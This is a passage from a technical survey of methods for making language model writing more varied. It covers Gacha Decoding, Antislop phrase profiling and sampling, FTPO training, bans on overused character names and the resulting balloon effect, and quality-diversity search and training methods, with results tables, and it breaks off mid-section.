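Here $X$ is the request, $Z$ is the plan and $Y$ is the text. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the amount of variation in the plans, and $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is how much of that variation a reader could recover from the texts. Eight equally likely plans carry three bits of variation. If a finished story always narrows the plan down to two candidates, the reader recovers two of the three bits, so $T$ is 2/3. A model that received eight plans and wrote the lighthouse story every time would have a $T$ of zero.

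### How Gacha Decoding works

In Geng and colleagues' Gacha Decoding, the model proposes options and a separate program picks among them at random.

Take the request "Write a short story about two neighbors". One run might go as follows:

1. The model names up to four decisions that the request leaves open, such as setting, narrator, conflict and ending. It doesn't answer them yet.
2. It lists at least 32 possible settings. The program picks one with a random number generator, say a row of houseboats in winter.
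3. The conversation continues with that choice fixed, and the model lists at least 32 narrators who would suit it. The program picks a boy who delivers heating oil. The conflict and the ending follow in the same way, each list depending on all the earlier choices.
4. The model lists eight overall approaches that fit everything so far, and the program picks one.
5. In a new conversation, the model receives the request, the four choices and the approach, and writes the story. If a choice conflicts with the request, the model drops the choice.

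For this request, the chance of ending up with setting $s$, narrator $n$, conflict $c$ and ending $e$ is

$$P(s)\,P(n\mid s)\,P(c\mid s,n)\,P(e\mid s,n,c).$$

Each factor after the first depends on the choices already made. A language model builds a text from tokens in the same way, but here each step chooses an idea rather than a token. With 32 options at each of four steps and eight approaches at the end, there are about 8.4 million possible paths. The oil delivery boy would probably never appear on a general list of narrators, because only the houseboats make him a natural suggestion.

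The decisions also depend on the request, unlike DivLM's fixed quotas. If a request specifies a comic fantasy, the genre stays the same and something else varies.

### Results with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5

The table uses the same quality gate and 256 responses per request as before:

| Method | Opus 4.8, stories | Opus 4.8, chat | GPT-5.5, stories | GPT-5.5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 11.84 | 13.12 | 11.10 | 9.87 |
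| Persona | 8.37 | 5.54 | 6.73 | 3.22 |
| Random string | 6.14 | 2.89 | 5.14 | 2.05 |
| Direct | 5.53 | 1.84 | 5.27 | 1.94 |

Gacha Decoding also outscored the list prompt and verbalized sampling on every task with both models. Nearly all of its stories passed the gate (97.8% for Opus 4.8 and 98.9% for GPT-5.5), compared with only about 80% of direct stories. When asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment building, Claude wrote several in the second person using Gacha Decoding, but none of the other methods produced one in 256 attempts.

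A model describes eight features of each story, including genre, setting, narrator and tone, using a short phrase for each. The story score measures how varied the phrases are, averaged over the eight features. Every method's prompt named these features, so the comparison is fair, but Gacha Decoding is especially well suited to a test whose categories are given in advance. The chat results are a useful check because those prompts named no features, and Gacha Decoding's lead over direct prompting was even larger. The quality results are less certain because they depend on one judge, Qwen3.6-27B.

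Geng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are story scores with 128 responses per request:

| Version | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.08 | 9.53 |
| Model picks from its own list | 6.75 | 6.41 |
| Model makes each decision without a list | 7.50 | 6.38 |
| Model lists complete plans, program picks one | 8.20 | 7.95 |
| Program picks each decision independently | 8.40 | 8.20 |

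The outside randomness made the biggest difference. When told to choose at random, the models kept choosing options near the middle of the list. Opus 4.8 did worse choosing this way than with no list. Letting each choice shape the next list added about 1.7 points for Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT-5.5. Applying similar randomness to tokens ruined the text. At extreme temperatures, GPT-OSS-120B's story score fell from 5.25 to nearly zero, because almost nothing passed the gate.

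A test with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, comes close to the complete collapse that Zhang, Yu and colleagues assumed in their proof. The same prompt then produces the same response every time. These are GPT-OSS-120B's story scores:

| Method | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 9.44 | 9.20 |
| Persona | 6.71 | 6.58 |
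| Random string | 5.12 | 4.74 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.49 | 0.65 |
| List | 1.93 | 0.06 |

The methods that bring in variation from outside hardly changed, while the scores of the two list methods fell sharply. This was partly due to repetition, but long lists also often turned into nonsense under greedy decoding. A score below 1 means that for many requests, no story passed the gate.

Across five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, Gacha Decoding also produced more variety with models that scored higher on a test of instruction following. The variety of stories from direct prompting, measured without the gate, was about the same for the 2-billion-parameter model (5.85) and the 27-billion-parameter one (5.79).

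### Cost, length and single answers

With these settings, each story takes seven calls to the model: one to name the decisions, four to list options, one to list approaches and one to write. A set of 256 stories therefore takes 1,792 calls, compared with 256 for direct prompting and 32 for lists of eight.

Geng and colleagues instead emphasize the number of responses needed for the same variety. On chat requests with Opus 4.8, the list prompt needed 256 responses to match about 55 from Gacha, or 4.7 times as many. This comparison counts finished responses and leaves out the planning. The 55 Gacha responses take 385 calls, while 256 responses in lists of 32 take only eight. The calls differ in size, though, since each list call produces 32 full answers and most Gacha calls produce short options. For short answers, a good list prompt is the obvious thing to try first.

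Lists suit long texts poorly because all the texts must share the space in one response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that quality fell as they increased the list from 1 to 20 poems, and Geng and colleagues couldn't go beyond eight stories without losing quality. Listing ideas and then writing each text separately avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer planning methods for anything longer than a page, though none of these experiments tested novels or long chapters.

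Someone who needs only one story gains less from asking for several. Verbalized sampling can still help if a program picks one of the five at random, but the user waits and pays for four stories that nobody reads. If a judge picks the best one instead, the preference for familiar stories could return. Gacha Decoding avoids the unread stories by returning only one, but it takes seven calls, and the story may have a setting the user would never have chosen.

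A prompt also affects only the people who use it. Anyone who types "Write a story" still gets the model's usual story, unless the developer applies a method like this automatically or, as Geng and colleagues suggest, trains the model on the varied texts the method produces.

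## Suppressing overused words and phrases

Language models use some words, names and phrases far more often than human writers do, and researchers call this wording slop. In machine-written fiction, for example, the heroine is often named Elara and her voice is often "barely above a whisper." Regular readers learn to recognize such wording, and on one view they notice repeated names, phrases and sentence patterns far more than repeated plots. A developer can find the repeated wording by counting and remove it directly, without changing the reward or the request.

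The claim about readers is plausible but hard to test, because people disagree about what slop is. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites a study by Shaib and colleagues in which pairs of annotators labeled texts as slop or not. Their agreement ranged from −0.15 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overused wording is easier to measure, because a program can count it.

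### Profiling a model against human text

The most developed method comes from Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*. They have a model write 2,000 texts from Reddit's creative writing prompts, then compute a ratio for each word or short phrase $p$:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}.$$

Here $f$ is the frequency in the model's texts or in human ones. The human frequencies of single words come from a general word-frequency database, and those of phrases come from Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books. The program drops common words from phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" stands for a heart that hammered against someone's ribs. These are some of the highest ratios for Gemma 3 12B:

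| Word or phrase | Frequency relative to human text |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

The ratio of model use to human use can be very large simply because an item is rare in human text, as "Elara" is. But some raw counts are also high. Mistral Small 3.1 used "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its responses to 96 prompts.

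Paech and colleagues compared the profiles of 67 models. A profile includes a word or phrase only if it appears in responses to at least three prompts, which excludes names used in only one story. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 68.7%. The profiles still differ enough between model families that each model needs its own.

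The profile then becomes a list of banned patterns. The list for Gemma has 2,000 patterns, with quotas of 1,000 for single words, 500 for two-word phrases and 500 for three-word phrases.

### The Antislop sampler

The Antislop sampler enforces the list while the model writes:

1. The program scans the text after each new token for a complete banned string.
2. When it finds one, it returns to the string's first token.
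3. It multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength setting between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again from the adjusted probabilities. A filter called min-p first removes any token that is much less likely than the top one.
5. If the same token comes up again, the program lets the string stand at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

At full strength, the token becomes ten billion times less likely, which is effectively a ban. Lower settings let a listed word through when there is no good alternative. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. At one point the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is only about 5% as likely as that, and the filter in this example requires 10%, so "Tapestry"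 is the only candidate left. With $s = 0.4$, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and "Mural" would be about five times as likely as "Tapestry".

In tests, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required a particular phrase. With such prompts, alternatives are probably even less likely than in the tapestry example.

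The sampler can also match sentence patterns written as regular expressions, which are search templates with gaps for varying words. Paech and colleagues used them to eliminate the "It's not X, it's Y" construction from Qwen3-4B's output.

### Token bans, other samplers and instructions

A simpler method forbids the first token of each banned string, but other words can start with the same token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also rules out every other word that begins with the token "cat". The Antislop sampler avoids this by waiting until the whole string has appeared before it acts.

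Two other samplers target different kinds of repetition. DRY (Don't Repeat Yourself) blocks sequences of words that have already occurred in the current text. It stops a story from looping but can't detect a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand stories. XTC (Exclude Top Choices) removes the most probable tokens above a threshold, so the model continues in a less obvious way. It has no list of overused phrases, so it can remove a good word and leave a less probable cliché.

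A user can also tell the model what to avoid. Paech and colleagues warn that this can backfire, and Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found some evidence that it does. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, then forbade that answer, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. In 27% of the failures, the instruction made the word more likely. In most of the others, it reduced the probability too little.

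Slop is wording that a model is likely to produce, so instructions may be least effective against the phrases that most need suppressing. But a story allows far more alternatives than a question about a capital city, and other experiments found that models follow short, explicit lists fairly well. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had models play an Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card. Gemma 3 4B complied on 91.2% of the cards. The larger gpt-oss-20b complied on 97.4% when it reasoned first and 72.2% when it didn't.

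Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested instructions on stories in four languages by 20 models. They measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, the chance is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

It averaged 7.3% without any instruction. Asking for names that weren't clichés made no reliable difference, and the figure rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. Giving each model a list of its own 20 most common names to avoid worked much better, cutting the chance that two characters shared one of the model's usual names from 7.0% to 0.2%.

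### Final Token Preference Optimization

The sampler slows the model down, so Paech and colleagues also developed a way to train the bans into its weights. Final Token Preference Optimization, or FTPO, learns from the moments when the sampler backtracks. Each training example has three parts:

- The text so far, such as a request for a story and the opening "Once upon a time, Princess".
- The rejected token, which began the banned string. Here it is "Elara".
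- The chosen tokens, which are plausible alternatives that passed the sampler's filter, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

FTPO adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Write $y[c]$ for the logit of a chosen token, $y[r]$ for that of the rejected token, and $\Delta_c = y[c] - y[r]$ for the gap between them. The first of three loss terms pushes each chosen token above the rejected one by a margin $m$:

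$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log(1+e^{m-\Delta_c})}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

The weight $w_c$ is $(m-\Delta_c)/m$, clamped between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin $m$ is 2, the default, and "Elara" starts with a logit of 6, "Nadia" with 4 and "Freya" with 3. Both alternatives trail "Elara", so both have a weight of 1. If training moves the three logits to 2.5, 4.7 and 3.7, "Nadia" leads "Elara" by 2.2, so its weight falls to 0 and it no longer contributes. "Freya" leads by 1.2, so its weight is 0.4.

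The second term limits how far the chosen and rejected logits can move from their original values. It allows free movement within a window $\tau$, then charges the square of the excess:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\big(|y[j]-y_{\text{ref}}[j]|-\tau,\,0\big)^2.$$

$T$ is the set of chosen and rejected tokens, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's logit. The third term has no free window, so it penalizes any change to the logits of all other tokens in the vocabulary. The total loss is the first term plus a weighted sum of the other two.

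Working on logits confines the change to the intended tokens. Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one of them raises the rest. In one of the paper's runs, training lowered the rejected tokens' logits by an average of 3.93. If "Elara" started with 90% of the probability and only its logit fell by that much, its share would drop to 15%, and every other token would become about 8.5 times as likely. A KL penalty compares probabilities, so it would penalize that increase as drift and change unrelated logits to compensate. A penalty on logits would not, because those logits haven't moved.

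Both safeguards were necessary. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the margin cutoff, the model removed 98% of the listed patterns but ended up repeating single words. Removing the second term cut the model's writing score from 67.8 to 39.7.

### Suppression, quality and speed

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO trained on the same final-token examples, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens. The lexical diversity score combines several counts of different words and word sequences, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

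| Gemma 3 12B | Listed patterns removed (%) | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

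The Antislop sampler removed all the listed patterns, even with 8,000 on the list, and its writing scored higher for quality than the original model's. Token bans made the model unusable at 2,000 patterns, and at 8,000 the quality score was 28. Five of the six criteria in GPT-5's rubric concern defects, such as spelling errors, incoherence and repetition, so the scores are good evidence that FTPO and the sampler don't damage the text, but weaker evidence about how good the stories are.

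The sampler slows generation. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so a one-hour job would take about 3 hours with the shorter list and 25 with the longer one. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since few users would need lists that long. Token bans, DPO and FTPO involve no backtracking.

FTPO also removed 89.5% of 1,000 patterns from Mistral Small 3.2. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer and removed 66.4%.

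FTPO removed about 90% of the listed patterns in its best runs, while lexical diversity stayed between 95 and 102% of the original level across all three model families. Paech and colleagues fairly present this as a sign that FTPO did no harm, but it also means that the texts became no more varied by this measure. Replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" throughout a story, for example, leaves the number of different words unchanged. The researchers didn't measure plot, so the stories could have kept the same plots and settings with new names and descriptions.

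A model can use many different words within a text and still repeat the same overused phrases from one text to the next. Roongta and colleagues compared text from 18 models with human emails, blog posts, tweets and workplace chat written before ChatGPT. Every model had higher lexical diversity than the human texts in all four categories.

### What replaces a banned phrase

FTPO's chosen tokens are the model's own next choices, so one of them could become the new cliché. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that this happens with names. When they banned each model's 20 most common names, these became the new favorites (with counts per roughly 200 stories):

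| Model | Top name without the ban | Top name with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None above 4 | Zorvath (78) |

This is called the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. In the most extreme case, Llama rarely named its characters until the list of forbidden names drew attention to naming. The new names were also less natural. The share that appear in official birth-name records fell from 52% to 20% for English names and from 43% to 9% for German ones.

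Suppressing overused names led models to repeat some new favorites instead (the balloon effect), but it still removed most of the repetition. Excluding Llama, the chance that two characters shared a new favorite name rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, while the chance that they shared any name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%.

A version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO had similarly mixed results. The chance of a shared name was 4.4%, about half the ordinary model's. "Elara" was no longer among its three most common names, but "Tiber" was still the most common. When the researchers also gave this model a list of 20 forbidden names, "Fitzwilliam" became the most common, with 51 characters.

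Nobody has shown the same effect for descriptive phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer", but they haven't tested it.

Models can also keep using an overused word in a slightly different form. In the Taboo experiment, all of gpt-oss-20b's violations after reasoning were words related to the forbidden ones, although Candussio and colleagues had explicitly prohibited related forms too. The Antislop sampler matches whole words, so a ban on "flickered" doesn't cover "flickering" unless the list includes both. Banning every word with the same stem would catch both forms, but it would also block harmless words.

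Sentence patterns are even harder to suppress, because the same construction can be a cliché in one place and useful in another. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint about epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure behind "This is not a course. It is a journey." The preprint found early signs that models overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others, so a universal ban would worsen the underuse.

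### Repeating the profile

A developer can profile the model again and ban any new phrases it has started to overuse. The Antislop software can do this by generating a second set of texts with the first bans in force, comparing them with human writing and extending the list. But the published settings for the 2,000-pattern Gemma run allow no additions after the first round. The run's 92.4% suppression therefore applies to a fixed list, and newly overused phrases wouldn't have lowered that figure.

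For names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues show that continuous profiling works. In their method, speculative naming, the model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program scores every name by its share of characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is larger. It picks set $i$ with probability proportional to

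$$\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the model's stated probability, $s_i$ is the sum of the set's scores and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set has a stated probability of 0.6 and a score of 0.3, and another has 0.4 and a score of zero. With $\lambda = 10$ and no other sets, the program picks the fresher names 93% of the time. DivLM's reward for unshared names follows a similar principle during training, but it compares only the stories in one group.

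A stricter version avoids any set containing a name with a share of 2% or more, unless every set has one. It lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, and the share of officially recorded names stayed much closer to normal than under the ban. Each story took 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the list of options, since the method reached 0.8% with no penalty. The running count mainly removed names that kept recurring. Without it, "Elara" remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B.

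Near-variants appeared here too. Gemini's most common names under the strict version were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which the main measure counts as three different names. The average chance of a match was 0.4% for full names and 1.0% for first names alone.

Repeated profiling also needs a stopping point, because some name will always be the most common. The strict version reuses names less than human fiction does, and it's not yet clear how much reuse is right. Three readers who compared pairs of stories preferred the strict version's names in six of the eight comparisons with a clear winner, but eight comparisons are too few to establish a preference. Readers comparing two stories also can't notice a name that recurs across hundreds, which is the repetition the method is meant to reduce.

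A list of overused words also goes out of date when the model changes. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", once typical of ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found a similar shift in published writing when it tracked seventeen words associated with AI in papers from a human-computer interaction conference. Eleven had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026. Some authors may themselves have started avoiding these words. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) concludes that a list of typical AI words fixed in 2024 would miss some of the AI influence on 2026 texts.

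Newer habits can be less obvious than single words. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), an analysis from the marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do. But it uses negative descriptions, which say what a thing is not, 12 times as often as they do.

### Habits that developers traced or banned

Sometimes a developer can find the cause of a model's verbal habit and remove it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company later traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

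In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for training its model's Nerdy personality tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The reward applied only to that personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when developers reused the model's responses as examples for later fine-tuning.

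OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. The filtering required some judgment, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI instructed its coding assistant, Codex, to avoid mentioning goblins.

Anthropic has also instructed a model to avoid verbal habits, though without saying what causes them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 tells it to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The stated reason is that such words sound disingenuous. With only three entries, the list is closer to the short lists that models followed well in experiments than to Antislop's thousands of patterns.

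## Keeping a varied population instead of one best writer

Variety is a property of a collection of texts, but a ban on overused words changes one text at a time. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should search for a collection of texts, prompts or models that are good and differ from one another.

The best argument for keeping a varied population is that each story then competes only with others of its kind. When a judge ranks all stories together, a horror story with a score of 7 loses to every romance with a score of 8. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best example found in each of many categories, so the horror story has to beat only other horror stories. Keeping it may also lead to a better story later, because writers often reach a good idea by reworking an odd one, and a search that discards odd drafts early can't do that.

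### Filling a grid with stories

The best-known quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The developer picks the features that should vary and divides each into ranges to form a grid. The program keeps the best item it has found for each cell in an archive. Early uses relied on features that a program could measure, such as the height and mass of a simulated robot. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to creative writing by having language models judge each text's quality and category.

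Their version, QDAIF, works as follows:

1. A language model writes the first texts from three handwritten examples, chosen to cover a range of categories.
2. The program picks a text from the archive at random and puts it into a prompt as an example. The model continues with a new text of a similar kind, which serves as the mutation.
3. A judge model answers yes or no to a question about the new text's quality or relevance. The program turns the probabilities of the two answers into a quality score. Similar questions place the text on each axis, for example between romance and horror.
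4. The new text enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the text already there, which it replaces.

Take a grid with two genres and two endings, and quality scores from 0 to 1. Partway through a search, it might look like this:

| | Happy ending | Tragic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Horror | empty | 0.7 |

The quality-diversity score, or QD score, is the sum of the best score in each cell, which is 2.2 here. Now the model writes three more stories. A happy romance scores 0.85, so it does not replace the one with 0.9. A tragic horror story scores 0.8 and replaces the one with 0.7. A horror story with a happy ending scores only 0.4 but fills the empty cell. The QD score rises to 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.7.

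A program that kept the four best of these six stories would hold those scoring 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average is 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the archive, but they fill only two cells and have a QD score of 1.7. The QD score favors coverage, so four mediocre stories scoring 0.5, one per cell, add up to more than two excellent ones scoring 0.95.

### How much the archive helped

Bradley and colleagues tested QDAIF on opinions about plant-based food and on stories about a spy and a politician. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations, and they repeated it with five random seeds. They compared QDAIF with four simpler methods:

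- Fixed prompt: the model always sees the same three examples.
- Shuffled prompt: the same examples appear in varying order.
- Random search: every new text joins the pool of possible examples.
- Quality only: the pool keeps just the 100 texts that the judge rates highest.

QDAIF had significantly higher QD scores than all four. That is partly by design, because QDAIF searches for exactly what the QD score measures, using the same judge. The human study is a better test. Co-authors and selected colleagues rated texts without knowing which method had produced them, and assigned each text to a category. These averages cover the opinions and two story tasks, one varying the genre and the other the ending:

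| Method | Human QD score | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.900 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.133 |
| Shuffled prompt | 0.696 | 3.500 |
| Quality only | 0.650 | 3.533 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.300 |

QDAIF's lead over the fixed prompt almost disappears here, and people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher. QDAIF did better against the quality-only search, which kept only the judge's favorites and had less coverage and worse texts by human standards.

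Bradley and colleagues also found that the judge's scores tracked human ratings poorly at the very top, between 0.995 and 1. An archive is especially vulnerable to this problem because the program keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, and some of those scores will be mistakes.

A later experiment used GPT-4 to write and judge poems in five forms and five tones. GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score for the 25 cells was 250. After 200 iterations, QDAIF reached 130, compared with 76 for 200 unguided poems and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem. But QDAIF left some cells empty, including some for limericks. The researchers then named a random form and tone in each rewriting request. This version did about as well as asking GPT-4 for poems in random forms and tones without any evolution.

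A capable model can fill many categories on request once someone has named them. Evolution is more useful to a writer who wants to develop a particular poem, because the rewrites can carry its imagery into new forms.

### Evolving the prompt

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, store a prompt with each text in the archive. Each prompt consists of eight vectors rather than words, about 32,000 numbers in total, and goes in front of the user's request. The language model, Llama-3-70B in the main experiments, doesn't change. To get a new text, the program adds random noise to a stored prompt, blends two prompts, or estimates which change would move the text toward a part of the grid with few texts. That estimate takes nine runs of the model.

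Most of the evidence for this method, QD-LLM, comes from Python programming. That includes the cost comparison and the tests that removed one component at a time. Guo and colleagues also ran one writing test, with 300 story prompts and GPT-4 scoring coherence, fluency and relevance:

| Method | QD score | Share of cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 36.4 | 0.26 |
| QDAIF | 44.8 | 0.37 |
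| QD-LLM | 63.3 | 0.52 |

QD-LLM's QD score was 41% higher than QDAIF's because it filled 41% more cells; the average quality of a filled cell was practically the same. Ordinary sampling filled half as many cells as QD-LLM, but their average quality was about 15% higher. The value of filling more cells depends on what the cells represent. Guo and colleagues defined them by sentiment, formality, readability and position on a two-dimensional map of text embeddings, so one plot told in formal prose and again in short, simple sentences could fill two cells.

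### Choosing the axes

An archive varies only in the ways someone specified. When Bradley and colleagues used an axis from "hero spy" to "hero politician", many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. Similarly, an axis for genre doesn't make the search cover both first-person and third-person narrators.

Each added axis multiplies the number of cells. The categories that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used to train DivLM (nine genres, three styles and three tones) would make a grid of 81 cells. Adding two endings and two points of view would raise that to 324, and a run of 2,000 iterations would average only about six attempts per cell.

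The number of model calls also rises. With two axes, each attempt takes one call to write the text and three to judge its quality, genre and ending. A full run needs 8,000 calls, all for stories about the same spy and politician. A publisher might accept that for a premise it plans to use often, but running it for a single request makes little sense.

An alternative is to drop the grid and let a language model decide whether each new item is different enough to keep. *QD-Rec* (2026) tried this with recommendations instead of stories. The archive kept growing, but its semantic diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries fell within the region the archive already covered. Growth in an archive built this way is therefore weak evidence that its contents are becoming more varied.

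### Using an archive to train the model

Like a better prompt, an archive helps only the people who use it, unless the developer also trains the model on it.

Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, tried this kind of training. Before reinforcement learning, their program searches for different correct solutions by the base model and stores at most one per cell. During GRPO training, it repeatedly shows the model samples from this archive. The combined loss is

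$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}},$$

where the replay loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the archived solutions. Lowering it makes those solutions more likely. The weight $\mu$ is only 0.05.

The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B-Base and had nothing to do with prose. The model translated questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and a program checked each answer by running the query. Moussa and colleagues counted the different correct strategies in 128 attempts per question:

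| Training | Correct on one attempt (%) | Distinct correct strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with replay of the archive | 52.5 | 9.1 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary correct samples | 51.7 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 56.9 | 3.0 |

Plain GRPO also ended with 3.0 strategies, so fine-tuning on varied examples beforehand made no lasting difference. Reinforcement learning removed the variety again, whereas replay during training preserved much of it. Ordinary samples provided 4.4 of the 6.1 additional strategies, and the quality-diversity search provided the other 1.7.

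This is encouraging, but it may not transfer to writing. A database can confirm that a rare query is correct, whereas a judge would have to decide whether a rare kind of story belonged in the archive, and any bias in that decision would enter the training data. Moussa and colleagues also tested the model on mathematics, but they measured accuracy there, not variety.

### Rewarding the whole set

Training can also treat a set of drafts as the thing to improve, without storing an archive. Darling gives each draft its own reward. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, instead give one reward to the whole set:

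$$f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\right) d(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n).$$

$R(\tau_i)$ is the quality of draft $i$, and $d$ is the fraction of drafts that are distinct, or zero if all of them are the same. The update then strengthens or weakens every draft in the set equally. Applied to sets of four stories, the formula would give:

| Set | Average quality | Distinct fraction | Reward |
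|---|---|---|---|
| Four lighthouse stories, each scoring 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Three lighthouse stories scoring 0.9, one farm story scoring 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Four plots scoring 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.675 | 1 | 0.675 |
| Four plots scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 | 0.675 | 1 | 0.675 |

Sharing the reward protects unusual drafts that aren't good yet, such as the plot with a score of 0.5. But in the last set, training reinforces a worthless story as strongly as each of the three excellent ones. Sampling many sets should partly correct this, since a worthless story lowers the average quality of every set it joins.

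Hamid and colleagues prove that the objective resists collapse in a simplified case where answers are either right or wrong. Once one correct answer becomes probable enough, training stops favoring sets that contain only that answer. Their experiments were on moving through grid worlds and finding triangles in graphs. On the grid-world task Bosslevel, their method succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for PPO, the standard algorithm it modifies. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, but its tests are simulated household tasks and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Neither paper tests set-level rewards on writing.

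### Training several writers

A set-level reward still produces one model. A population in the fuller sense would have several, each trained to write well and unlike the rest. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from this objective for a population of $N$ models:

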